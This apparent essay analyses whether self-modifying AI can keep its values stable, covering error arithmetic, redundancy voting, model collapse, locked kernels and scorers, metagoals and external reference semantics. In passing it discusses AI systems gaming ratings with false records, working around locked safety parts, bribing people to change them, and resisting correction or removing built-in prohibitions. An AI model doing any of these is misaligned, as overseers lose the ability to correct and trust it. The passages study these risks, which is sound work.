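Christiano worked on the probabilistic version of the problem but doubts that anyone needs to solve it before building capable AI. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he considers an agent that shares people's values and estimates things as well as they do. The value of creating a successor is one more quantity for it to estimate. If it is as good at this as people are, it will not predictably rate successors too high or too low, and it will weigh the risk of a change against the benefit. On this view, judging a successor is a special case of reasoning about things one has not had time to work out. Christiano expects that researchers will either have to solve the general problem on the way to human-level AI or be able to leave the special case to that AI.

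Christiano also does not think that a self-improving AI would have to survive billions of risky changes. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8), and by then the early design work is obsolete. So only tens of changes may matter. Developers could test small changes in batches, and the old version could monitor the new one at work. These checks would reveal ordinary bugs. The dangerous bugs are those that leave a program working almost exactly as intended but change what it is trying to achieve. Christiano thinks these are much easier to avoid than bugs in general.

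He also denies that people have the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids. They trust themselves because of their track record, as they trust a well-informed colleague, and can overrule their own opinions when they learn something new. A person who discovers that they assign a 49 per cent probability to the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50 per cent" can change their mind and believe it.

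This is a good reason to think that Löb's theorem is mainly a problem for agents that insist on proof. It answers the worry about drift less persuasively, because Christiano's imagined agent begins with good judgement and good values, and would probably handle most changes to itself sensibly. The worry is about an agent whose judgement has already worsened, and which may have a flawed view of its own record. In reply to a related objection, Christiano says that any effective reasoner will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions. That seems right, but the anti-inductor adopts the patterns that have failed. His other safeguards, such as batch testing and supervision by older versions, check the new system against something besides its own current beliefs.

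Recent self-improving systems have mostly followed his advice and used tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits its own code but does not require proofs. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the system raised its score from 20 to 50 per cent on a set of real software-repair tasks.

A test can mislead by chance, and a system that tries enough useless changes will eventually find one that passes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by limiting the total risk of error across all changes. Suppose the system's designers will accept a 5 per cent risk that it ever adopts a change that is no improvement. They could allow a 2.5 per cent risk of error on the first proposed change and 1.25 per cent on the second, halving the risk each time. The total then stays below 5 per cent however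 many changes the system considers. But later changes need stronger evidence, so the system takes longer to test them and misses more real improvements.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no computable test can accept every improvement and reject everything else. A candidate program could run the test on itself, then perform badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Such a test is possible if the system considers a finite number of proposals and evaluates each within fixed limits, as any real system must.

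Even then, a statistical certificate covers only the objective the test measures. In the same paper, a system chooses changes using an imperfect proxy for its true score, and the true score falls even though the system never modifies its goals.

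## How errors build up with nothing to compare against

Some changes to a mind are accidental. A rewrite that speeds up one component may break another, and a copying fault may alter an entry in memory. Few people would dispute the worry's fourth premise, that such accidents happen. Its conclusion is that they accumulate, and whether they do is largely a question of arithmetic.

Suppose a coding agent has a habit of opening the cited lines before it trusts a note, and each change to the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking that habit by accident. If the accidents are independent and nothing repairs the damage, the habit survives n changes with probability

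(1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

If each change carries an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying a feature, the feature's chance of surviving is 95 per cent after 50 changes, 37 per cent after 1,000 and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. If Christiano is right that only tens of changes will matter, a risk of this size may be tolerable. But in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky asks for techniques that could guarantee an AI's values through a billion self-modifications in a row. To give a feature a 99 per cent chance of surviving that many changes, the risk from each would have to be about 1 in 100 billion. Nobody could establish such a low rate by testing, because it would take hundreds of billions of trials without a failure.

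This is why Yudkowsky turned to proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Lobian Obstacle* (2013) explains that the aim was to avoid giving each modification a separate chance of disaster, not to achieve absolute safety. Proofs from the same axioms share the risk that those axioms are false. If that risk is 1 per cent, a billion correctly checked proofs still have a 99 per cent chance of all being right.

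The total risk can also stay low without proof if the risk shrinks fast enough with each change. If the first change carries a risk of 1 per cent and each later change a tenth of the risk before it, the habit has a 98.9 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Wu and colleagues' statistical tests rely on this too, allowing half as much error at each new proposal. The accidents may also share a cause. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent's design contains a flaw that will eventually break the habit, and nothing else can break it, the habit has a 99 per cent chance of lasting through any number of changes. A thousand changes without trouble would be some evidence that the flaw is absent, but very little if the flaw would break the habit only once in a million changes.

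The survival formula also assumes that nobody ever repairs the habit. If each change had a 1 per cent chance of restoring a broken habit, the habit would be intact about 91 per cent of the time in the long run. The chance of repair depends on what has broken. An agent whose search routine fails will do badly at its work, which gives it a reason to look for the fault, but an agent that has stopped checking its notes may not notice, because checking was how it found mistakes.

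In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky says he expects that, by default, a carelessly built AI will make haphazard changes to itself that improve it overall but may let its values drift. Once the AI is capable enough to guarantee its further changes, he expects its values to stay fixed. On this account, if the first thousand modifications damaged its values, a billion safe ones at the end would preserve the damage.

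### Three copies and a vote

A mind can repair some accidental damage without outside help if it keeps spare copies of its contents. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how in his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics*, which ask how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. His simplest method is to run three copies of a component and accept whatever result at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

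3η² − 2η³.

If each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time.

Suppose an agent keeps three copies of a yes-or-no entry, all of which it can edit. Each week, each copy has a 1 per cent chance of switching to the wrong value and staying wrong until repaired. Every Sunday the agent compares the three and overwrites any that disagrees with the other two. A single copy would have a 37 per cent chance of staying correct for 100 weeks. With the Sunday repairs, the correct value has a 97 per cent chance of being in the majority at every comparison over the same period.

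Repairing the copies matters as much as having them. If the agent waited 100 weeks before making its first comparison, the majority would be right only 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than keeping one copy. Three copies are better than one only while each copy is more likely than not to be working. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) found the same thing in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, when they studied computers for spacecraft, where nobody could replace a broken part.

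Their remedy was to vote on smaller parts. If a computer has a 37 per cent chance of completing its mission, running three whole computers and comparing their final outputs would lower that chance. But if engineers divide the computer into 67 modules, triplicate each one and add voting circuits that are 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance rises to 95 per cent. With 1,000 modules it would be nearly 99 per cent. Beyond that it falls again, because there are so many voting circuits that most failures come from them. For a mind, this suggests comparing copies entry by entry, since two copies damaged in different places can still repair each other with the help of a third.

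With five copies, the weekly risk of a wrong majority falls to about 0.001 per cent. With fifteen, the agent could go through a billion rounds of damage and repair with less than one chance in a thousand of losing the entry. So if the damage to each copy is independent and the comparisons are reliable, a modest number of copies can keep accidental damage from changing a mind's stored contents over a billion rounds, without any outside standard.

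Keeping copies independent is harder in a mind than in a set of circuits, because a mind that edits itself can make the same mistaken edit to every copy. If this happens in one week out of a thousand, the weekly risk is at least 0.1 per cent, however many copies there are. That is more than three times the risk with three independent copies.

The part that compares the copies can also go wrong. If it gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the chance of error after a vote is

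ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Von Neumann studied what happens when the results of one round of votes become the inputs to the next. If the component that counts the votes has a low failure rate, the overall error rate settles slightly above it. For example, a component that fails 8 per cent of the time leads to a long-run error rate of roughly 10 per cent. If the component fails one sixth of the time or more, the overall error rate climbs towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss. An AI that can rewrite all of itself can also rewrite the component that counts the votes.

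Even a perfect voter only restores what most copies already contain. Suppose a mind has a very large number of copies of an entry, and 60 per cent of them are false. In each round, it replaces every copy with the majority version from a random group of three. The false share rises from 60 per cent to 65, 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent, and is above 99 per cent after six rounds. If 40 per cent of the copies had been false at the start, the same procedure would have removed the error at the same speed, because it depends on which version is more common and not on which is true.

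Voting therefore preserves every mistake that was there when the agent made its copies. It can also undo learning, because if the agent corrects a wrong entry in only one of three copies, the next comparison will remove the correction as if it were damage. A correction has to be made in at least two copies to last, and a bad edit that reaches two copies will also survive the vote.

### Learning from one's own output

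Some of a mind's contents are not entries that it can copy exactly. A language model's knowledge, for example, is spread across its weights. One way to make a successor is to train it on text that the old model wrote. Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026) uses simple probability models to study what happens when a system does this repeatedly.

Take a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, and a model that mistakenly puts the figure at 50 per cent. The model generates a very long list of imaginary days, and its successor learns to predict them. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the successor gave to what came up. If Q is the old model's distribution and R is the successor's, the average penalty is

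H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q), the entropy of the old model's output, measures how unpredictable that output is and does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible successor therefore also assigns a probability of 50 per cent. This penalty, like the Brier score, is strictly proper.

If a system imitated itself perfectly, its original error would neither grow nor shrink. Zenil argues that any improvement must therefore come from something other than imitation, such as a further objective or a process for selecting examples, and that this addition then needs examining as part of the loop.

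Real successors learn from a limited number of examples, and this is where drift comes in. Suppose the model generates only N imaginary days and the successor adopts whatever proportion of them were rainy. If 54 days out of 100 happen to be rainy, the next model says 54 per cent and generates its own days at that rate. Zenil measures the variety in a model's output by

V = 1 − Σqᵢ²,

where qᵢ is the probability of each outcome. V is the chance that two days picked at random will have different weather. On average, each round multiplies V by 1 − 1/N, so the model loses 1/N of its remaining variety. With N = 1,000, it has 37 per cent left after 1,000 rounds. The figure is the same as for the agent's habit because the calculation is the same.

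If N stays fixed, the model eventually predicts rain either every day or never. This happens through drift alone, because the average change in each round is zero and nothing pushes the model towards either end. A model that starts at 50 per cent is equally likely to end up at each.

Larger samples slow the loss of variety, and samples that grow quickly enough can prevent total loss. If successive rounds use 4, 9, 16 and 25 imaginary days, and so on, then on average, half of the variety is never lost. Zenil stresses that this models repeated sampling, not neural networks in general. Experiments on trained models have found similar losses when new output replaces the old training data, but keeping the old data can prevent these losses.

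### How much outside evidence is enough

So far the model has received no news of the town's real weather. To represent such news, Zenil mixes an outside reference P into each update:

Q(t+1) = a(t)P + (1 − a(t))Q(t).

Here P is the true distribution, Q(t) is the model after t rounds, and a(t) is the share of the update that comes from outside. Each round multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − a(t). After many rounds, the remaining error is the original error multiplied by all these factors.

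It might seem that the outside share must stay above some minimum, but it can shrink towards zero and still remove the whole error. If a(t) is 1/(t + 2), the outside share is one half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter. The fraction of the error that remains is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1),

which tends to zero. If a(t) is 1/(t + 2)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. They also tend to zero, but the remaining fraction is

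3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …,

which never falls below one half. The table compares these schedules with a constant share of 1 per cent and with no outside evidence at all.

| Outside share in successive rounds | Error left after 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/100 every time | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
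| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

The weather model's estimate of how often it rains starts 20 percentage points too high. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the estimate falls to 30.2 per cent of days after 100 rounds and keeps improving. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it is 40.1 per cent after 100 rounds and never falls below 40, even though the model receives some correct evidence in every round.

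If the shares add up to infinity, the corrections eventually remove the whole error. If they add up to a finite total, some of the error remains for ever, unless a single round replaces the model entirely. The agent's habit can likewise last for ever if the risks to it add up to a finite total.

This calculation ignores sampling noise, which can outweigh a small correction. Zenil shows that the average squared error still tends to zero if the outside shares a(t) add up to infinity and N(t) × a(t) grows without limit, where N(t) is the number of examples in round t. For instance, the outside share could be 1/(t + 2) and the number of examples (t + 2)². The successor then learns from an average of two outside examples in the first round, three in the second and four in the third, and this number keeps growing even as the outside share tends to zero. If the model instead used 1,000 examples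 in every round, it would average fewer than one outside example per round after about 1,000 rounds, and the guarantee would not apply.

The first version of Zenil's paper claimed to prove that a system must degenerate as its share of outside data tends to zero. The revised version drops that claim and uses this schedule as a counterexample. This leaves a weaker but more useful result, that a self-improving system can generate nearly all of its own training data without degenerating, as long as the outside evidence keeps accumulating.

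### Autonomous but not closed

Some outside corrections are not part of the training data. A proof checker can reject a bad proof even if a machine wrote every proof in the collection. Zenil therefore distinguishes three kinds of loop by what decides whether a change is an improvement.

In a closed loop, the model generates examples and its successor learns to match them, with no outside check. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate almost everything, but something independent of it determines which outputs succeed. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules of chess determine who won, regardless of what the program believes. A program that rewrites code to make it faster can time the new version. In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system proposes an explicit account of how its data arose, derives predictions from it, and tests them.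 A system that has seen 2, 4, 6, 8 might propose the rule "successive even numbers", which predicts 10 and 12. Infinitely many other rules fit the first four numbers, and the next observation will rule out many of them.

A system can therefore be autonomous without being closed. It might run for years without human help while it designs experiments, builds instruments and submits proofs to a checker. A more capable system might get better evidence than a less capable one, because it could choose experiments for which rival theories predict different results. Conversely, a lot of human data does little to correct a model if the data only repeats what the model has already learned.

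Zenil illustrates the difference with a small experiment on 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. The learner sees the first eight digits and chooses a rule that fits them. In each of the next 14 rounds, it adds a digit to its evidence and chooses again. In the closed version, the learner's current rule supplies the new digit. In two other versions, the hidden rule supplies it. One of these uses a random position in the sequence, while in the other the learner picks the position where its leading candidate rules leave the most doubt.

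The closed learner predicted 54 per cent of later digits correctly, hardly better than guessing, and found the hidden rule in one case out of 48. When the learner was given true digits at random positions, it predicted 99 per cent correctly and found 42 of the rules. When it chose the positions, it found all 48, in an average of about five rounds. In all three versions, the learner's rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted.

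The design made it almost certain that the closed learner would fail, since it received no further information about the hidden rule. The perfect agreement is more informative, because it means that anyone who looked only at how well each learner's beliefs fitted its evidence could not have identified the one that was learning nothing. This is the strong reading of premise 3, and it holds here because the closed learner's new evidence came from the belief it was supposed to test. The other learners had an advantage in this comparison, because their outside source never made a mistake.

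Real evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn to exploit. A benchmark may reward the wrong thing, and a proof checker may certify a program that meets a badly written specification. Game results are a permanent standard for a chess program, but a general self-improver will need new tests when it takes up new subjects. Zenil accepts that such a system may revise its own tests, but requires each revision to be checked against some constraint that the system is not rewriting at the same time. Koch's evaluative lock led to a similar conclusion.

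The toy models leave out most of what happens in real training. They have a short list of possible outcomes and no limits on what the model can represent. They also ignore the effects of the training method, changes to the system's design and deliberate selection of examples. Zenil presents them as ways to isolate particular causes, not as simulations of any actual system.

They also assume that P never changes. Suppose the town's climate shifts after 1,000 rounds. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model by then gives new evidence only about a thousandth of the weight, so it needs roughly another 1,000 rounds to close half the gap. A model that kept its outside share at 1 per cent would need 69. Shrinking the outside share in this way eventually removes every error if P is fixed, but it makes the model slow to adjust when P changes.

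For a self-modifying mind, the formula's most important omission is that the update rule can change. The formula always moves the model towards P, whereas the anti-inductor would move away from P given the same evidence. The formula also sets the outside share, a(t), in advance. A mind that can rewrite all of itself could choose a(t) for its successors, and might set it to zero if it had come to distrust outside evidence.

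## Keeping part of the mind fixed

The obvious way to stop a mind from shutting out new evidence is to lock the part that must not change, as Lenat did with a small layer of Eurisko's code. The mind could then rewrite everything else and use the locked part as its standard.

Arguments for a locked part tend to run together three claims:

- During each change, something must stay unchanged.
- The same thing must stay unchanged through every change.
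- Whatever stays unchanged must be correct.

Koch's evaluative lock shows only that a mind needs some fixed criterion while it is choosing each change. It doesn't follow that the mind needs a permanent core, because different changes could use different criteria, just as every game of chess has a first player but not always the same one.

### Two modules that repair each other

A mind could rebuild itself the way sailors rebuild Neurath's boat at sea, replacing some parts while relying on the rest. Suppose it has two modules, A and B, each of which can read and rewrite the other. On Monday night A replaces whatever it finds faulty in B, and on Tuesday night B does the same to A. Each repair relies on a module that stays unchanged that night, but by Wednesday none of Sunday's code may remain.

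Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove something similar about programs that rewrite themselves. Such a program has a kernel, the part that carries out the rewriting. The program can't safely replace the instruction it is executing with arbitrary code, but it can replace its kernel in three steps and still work at every stage. It stores the new kernel as inactive data, changes a pointer so that the next version starts from the new kernel, and then overwrites the old kernel, which is now inactive.

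Zhang and colleagues conclude that any part of such a program can be rewritten, including a safety rule or the evaluator that enforces it. A rule is guaranteed to stay fixed only if something outside the program protects it, such as hardware that the program cannot write to. The theorem establishes what the program could become through some series of rewrites, not what it will become. An evaluator that rejects every change to itself will last as long as it keeps doing so.

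A mind with no permanent part can drift from its original instructions even if some part stays fixed during every repair. Suppose modules A and B each hold a copy of the instruction to open the cited lines before trusting a note, and one module repairs the other by making the other's copy match its own. An accident then damages one copy. If the damaged module is due for repair that night, the other module restores it. If it is due to do the repairing, it copies the damage to the other module, and the two then agree. If accidents strike at random, the original instruction has about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten of them.

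A third copy that neither module could write to would prevent this, but it would preserve a bad instruction just as well. An anti-inductor with a locked rule would go on forever predicting that the sun won't rise the next morning. Accuracy doesn't require permanence either, since a mind could replace one sound proof checker with a faster sound one every year and never accept a false proof.

### What engineers lock

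Some recent self-improving agents have a part they cannot edit. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent split into a fixed kernel and an editable "genome". The genome contains the agent's prompts, its tools and its procedure for finding its own weaknesses. The kernel contains the version history, the budget and the scorers. The designers let the agent edit whatever it might have a legitimate reason to change, but nothing that would let it change its own score. The kernel also keeps its own record of the agent's tool calls instead of relying on the agent's account.

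*Exo* (2026) similarly keeps part of its agent fixed, but the agent may revise even the procedures that govern when and how it tries to improve itself. The coding agent in *Ouroboros* (2026) can rewrite its code and prompts, but it cannot delete the five core principles of its written constitution, one of which preserves the operator's power to shut it down.

A locked scorer counts as an external standard even if it runs on the same computer as the agent, because the agent cannot modify it and the agent's current beliefs do not determine it. The proposal to keep the standard inside the mind therefore concedes much of the worry that a self-modifying AI needs an outside standard.

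However, fixing part of a system does not guarantee that the part will keep having its intended effect. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, expects that a system with some rigid parts and some flexible ones will often use the flexible parts to work around the rigid ones. Eurisko's rule H59 did this when it gamed the ratings with false records. The evidence from neural networks is mixed. According to *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), freezing the parameters that matter most for safety helps a model keep its basic safety during later training but also makes it less adaptable. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites an analysis in which freezing safety-critical neurons did not generally stop attacks that used further training.

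Goertzel adds that an advanced AI could persuade or bribe somebody to change the part it cannot change itself. He also doubts that people could write down a set of goals worth locking, since human values are ambiguous and keep evolving. This second objection is a good one against locking goals, but it is weaker against locking a scorer that times programs or checks proofs.

### What an update leaves alone

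Perrier's criterion of identity survives an update U if the two commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. Perrier calls whatever commutes with U the supplement, a word borrowed from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Two other operations are D, which tells the system's parts apart, and R, the representation of itself that the system builds using D.

Suppose a mind has seven notes in a trusted file and three in a doubtful one, written (7, 3). D marks the trusted file with a plus and the doubtful one with a minus, giving (7, −3). R is a self-model that lists only the trusted notes, giving (7, 0). The update U swaps the contents of the two files.

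| Operation | Apply it, then swap | Swap, then apply it |
|---|---|---|
| D, which marks the files plus and minus | (−3, 7) | (3, −7) |
| R, which lists the trusted notes | (0, 7) | (3, 0) |
| D twice, which removes the signs again | (3, 7) | (3, 7) |

Neither D nor the self-model commutes with the swap. Perrier proves that this is the normal case. If R is built by adding and multiplying copies of D and operations that commute with U, then UR − RU is a sum of terms each containing UD − DU. In the example, R is half of (1 + D), so UR − RU is half of UD − DU. The numbers match, since (−3, 7) is half of (−6, 14).

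The exception is when the terms cancel. A self-model that applies D twice just counts the notes in each file, and for this one

UD² − D²U = (UD − DU)D + D(UD − DU).

Applied to (7, 3), the two terms are (6, 14) and (−6, −14), so this self-model commutes with the swap although D does not.

Perrier is mainly interested in strong self-modification, where an update may alter the system's self-model or the tests used to distinguish its parts. He concludes that such a system remains the same only relative to whatever one chooses to hold fixed. After the swap, the mind still has ten notes, but its trusted file is different.

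The theorem is correct, and its proof takes a few lines of algebra, but it applies to far more than strong self-modification. Flipping a light switch also fails to commute with the operation that distinguishes "on" from "off". In the example, the mind only moved some notes and did not rewrite its labelling rule. So when U and D fail to commute, the mind may have rewritten its tests, or it may just have learned something that moved a note from one file to the other. The algebra also cannot be used to distinguish learning from damage, because it contains no notion of truth.

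Perrier also compares these systems to the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", in which nothing outside the sentence settles what "this" refers to. The comparison only restates the theorem. A mind that lists seven trusted notes on Monday and three on Tuesday has changed without contradicting itself.

Perrier's argument then leads to a dilemma. If the supplement lies outside the update, the change depends on something the system does not direct, and if it lies inside, it can change too. The two-module mind shows why the second possibility need not be a problem. Let A hold the number a and B hold b. Monday's repair turns (a, b) into (a, a), and Tuesday's repair turns (a, b) into (b, b). Each repair commutes with some criterion of identity that picks out something but not everything, but no such criterion commutes with both. The formalism therefore allows something to survive each change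 even if nothing survives all of them.

### Where checking runs out

Even a mind that keeps nothing fixed will contain something it has not checked. The coding agent could compare its way of checking notes with two others, then compare its way of making such comparisons with two others, and so on. If each level means trying three versions of the level below, ten levels take 59,049 trials. The agent has to stop somewhere, and the procedure it stops at governs all the others even though it has been checked the least. Some people who think about AI call this outermost layer the boundary, and argue that every justification an agent gives for its choices eventually rests on it. They worry that people can't check an AI any better than it can check itself, because an AI at least as capable as people could apply any of their methods to itself.

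But a mind can leave a procedure unexamined without keeping it fixed. It might review one procedure every day and never find a reason to alter it, while another that it has never examined changes by accident. The argument shows that each justification ends somewhere, but not that they all end in the same place or that this place should be kept fixed.

One reply is that the levels need not go on for ever, because a procedure for judging procedures can also judge itself. This replaces the endless series with a circle. Like Yudkowsky's defence of reflection, letting a procedure judge itself is good advice for a mind that started out reasonably well.

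Another reply divides unexamined material into floors and ceilings. Floors are foundations, such as axioms or the rules of probability. Ceilings are the quick judgements that a mind makes without thinking about how to make them. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, the floor is the model of the game that lets it search ahead, and the ceiling is the networks that suggest moves and quickly evaluate positions. Training can adjust the networks easily and often without changing the rules of Go, but an error in the rules would spoil every search. A mind therefore has more reason to protect its floors than its ceilings.

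Floors and ceilings also present different difficulties. Löb's theorem and related results obstruct attempts to justify a floor. The difficulty with ceilings is time, because a mind that justified every snap judgement would never finish. A logical inductor learns which of its own habits of thought to trust, but it is far too slow for this purpose.

A third reply is to accept a permanent part and try to justify it with a proof. The permanent part, called the core, is a small learning algorithm attached to a computer, called the envelope, on which it can run any program. The core treats the computer as part of its surroundings and learns how best to use it. The designers would prove a limit on the core's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best strategy in some class.

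A simpler case shows what such a proof can do. Suppose a mind combines the advice of N weather forecasters, giving more weight to those with better records, and pays a penalty between 0 and 1 each day. With a standard method of setting the weights, its expected total penalty after T days exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most

√(T ln N / 2).

For ten forecasters and 10,000 days, this is about 107, or roughly 0.01 a day, whatever the weather does.

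This partly answers the claim that the fixed part must be correct, because the weighting rule contains no opinion about the weather that could be wrong. It only has to respond to errors in the right way, and the proof shows that it does. But the guarantee is only relative to the mind's ten forecasters. If they are all anti-inductors, the mind will do about as well as the least bad of them. The guarantee also assumes that the penalties reaching the core are the real ones and that the machine runs the core as written. Anyone who relies on the proof must also trust its axioms. The checking still ends somewhere, but this seems a much better place to stop than an untested habit.

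### Goals about changing goals

Instead of locking anything, Goertzel would give an AI a metagoal, meaning a goal about how its other goals may change. Let G(t) be the AI's goals at time t, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. The simplest metagoal asks the AI to modify itself so that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)),

where N is a fixed interval and c is some number below 1. Each change in its goals must be smaller than the one before. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.9, all the changes together add up to less than 10.

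Goertzel argues that this would lead the AI towards a stable pattern of behavior. His argument draws on the contraction mapping theorem. If an operation brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor, repeating it leads to the same end point from every starting point. In practice, he expects small, continuing fluctuations because new events keep disturbing the goals.

The metagoal does not satisfy that condition by itself, because it compares an AI's goals only with that AI's own earlier goals. If goals are points on a line, one AI might start at 0 and move by 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, approaching 2, while another starts at 100 and approaches 102 in the same way. Both obey the metagoal with c = 0.6, and they stay 100 apart. So the metagoal does not correct goals that were wrong to begin with. Like Armstrong's limit on how far values may move, it could even prevent a correction if the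 AI learned late in the process that it had badly misunderstood its task.

In this version, the metagoal and the measure d stay fixed. Goertzel then lets the metagoal change, provided that its own changes also shrink, and finally lets d change too, using the current d to measure how far the new one has moved. Nothing in the AI is now permanent. To argue that the process still settles down, however, he introduces a "super-metric" that never changes and measures changes in the goals, the metagoal and d together. The AI doesn't use this super-metric, which is only a tool for analysing it, so relying on it in the argument is no evidence that the AI needs a permanent standard. But the argument does require the AI's changes to shrink by the super-metric as well, and Goertzel only sketches why they would.

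They might not, because a measure can understate how far the AI has moved. If d counts each successive step in some direction as half as long as the last, an AI could take a thousand equal steps that way and the measured total would still be less than twice the measured length of the first step. Goertzel lists a badly chosen measure among the ways the scheme could fail, along with rare extreme events, an environment that disturbs the goals faster than the metagoal can steady them, and the possibility that the AI's other modifications might gradually work around the metagoal. The last of these is also his objection to locked parts.

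A looser family of metagoals lets goals keep evolving but limits the change in each period to some amount k. The goals can still drift far over time, by as much as 1,000k after 1,000 periods. The supporting argument uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that, under certain conditions, there is some state that the process would leave unchanged, but not that the process will reach it. For example, rotating a disc about its centre leaves the centre in place, but every other point keeps circling and never gets there. Goertzel relies on the AI's own intelligent search to bring it close to such a state. He offers metagoals as a way to improve the odds, and rejects the idea that anyone could guarantee how an advanced AI will develop.

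### When the locked part stops mattering

All these schemes assume that designers can identify the part that governs the mind. Suppose they build a Bayesian reasoner and lock its update rule. The mind looks stable because the rule stays the same while its hypotheses and probabilities change. The objection from deep change is that the part designers can write down may not govern the mind, or may soon stop governing it.

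This reasoner might find it useful to write long arguments in its memory, and eventually do most of its thinking there, including weighing evidence and deciding what to look into next. The locked rule would be intact and still run perfectly, but the only hypotheses it handled would be "follow the latest argument" and "do not". The ideas that work as hypotheses would now be in memory, not in the place labeled "hypotheses". The standards for judging them would be in memory too, where the reasoner can edit them freely.

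A capable mind could make its locked core irrelevant without setting out to rebuild itself. Even if its old methods work, it may keep adopting better ways to think, and some of these may leave the core with little influence. Nobody has shown how often this would happen, so the objection is a reason to distrust guarantees about a locked core, but it doesn't establish that every core will lose its importance.

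Some constraints would still apply to an AI however much it rebuilt itself. For example, no mind can tell whether a fair coin landed heads without some information about the coin. But such constraints apply equally to minds that reason well and minds that reason badly, so a mind can't use them to judge which kind it is.

The objection applies less to a fixed scorer than to a fixed rule of reasoning. A scorer that selects which successor runs next keeps that control wherever the successor's reasoning takes place, and its designers do not need to know how the successor reasons. However, it can evaluate a successor only by the results it measures.

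## Treating one's own contents as a guess about something outside

A locked part of a mind works only while the mind cannot get around the lock. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed instead that an AI treat its goals as guesses about something outside it, much as it treats its beliefs about the weather. The AI would then have a reason to accept correction.

The proposal starts from the observation that when an AI can edit all of its code, its beliefs about its design and the design itself become nearly interchangeable. If the AI believes that some goal should have a weight of 28, it can write 28 where the weight is stored. When the AI rewrites itself, it works from its own description of its parts, and a part with no purpose in that description looks like dead code. A feature therefore survives repeated rewriting only if the description includes it and gives a reason to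 keep it. In a young AI, the reason may simply be that the programmers recommend it. Later, the AI or the programmers have to supply a better one.

Yudkowsky imagines a routine that makes an AI believe the sky is green and ignore all contrary evidence. A young AI will believe it, but one that has learned to ask why it holds its beliefs will find that no observation supports this one and will remove the routine. Yudkowsky expected an AI to remove built-in prohibitions, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in the same way. If the AI sees no good reason for a prohibition, its designers need a second prohibition to protect the first and a third to protect the second, and they have to fear every gain in its intelligence.

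### Features that grow back

A feature that the AI has reason to want may need no protection. If somebody replaces an AI's fast sorting routine with a slow one, the AI will switch back when it notices. If they also delete its memory of the fast routine, it will eventually invent the routine again, because it still wants to run quickly and can still work out how. Yudkowsky calls this self-production, and holds that any subgoal the AI could not produce for itself is unstable.

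Self-production can also repair accidental damage. If a coding agent lost the habit of checking its old notes but still understood why they go wrong, it might work out that it needed to check them. But self-production restores whatever the rest of the mind considers useful, so an anti-inductor would also restore its rule that past patterns are unlikely to continue. Sorting is an easy case because the agent can time its routines to see which is faster.

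Goals that the AI pursues for their own sake are harder to restore. An AI that wanted only giant cheesecakes would have no reason to reinvent a lost concern for people. As Yudkowsky recognised, it would also resist correction, for the same reason as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent.

Subgoals don't cause this trouble. An AI that pursues a subgoal only as a means to something else can see in advance that it should drop the subgoal if evidence shows it doesn't work. Yudkowsky proposed making an AI's final goals open to evidence too.

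### Three ways to describe an aim

He called the idea external reference semantics. The AI's goal is Friendliness, his name for conduct that benefits people and does not harm them, and its current account of Friendliness is a hypothesis, not a definition. Suppose the AI stores this account as a list under the label G0025: fulfil people's requests, don't override their wishes, and so on. It could describe its aim to itself in three ways:

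- to achieve whatever G0025 contains
- to achieve the items now on the list
- to achieve the thing outside the AI that the list approximates

An AI that aims at whatever list G0025 contains can succeed by replacing the list with an easier one. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic chess player has this fault. If the AI instead aims at the items now on the list, it has no reason to make the swap, because a future with an easier list would score worse by the present one. But for the same reason, it will resist programmers who have found a mistake in the list and want to correct it.

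An AI that aims at the thing outside avoids both faults. Editing the list does not change what the list is about, just as changing "blue" to "green" in the AI's concept of the sky does not change the sky. Corrections from somebody who knows more about Friendliness help the AI achieve its aim, so the AI has a reason to accept them.

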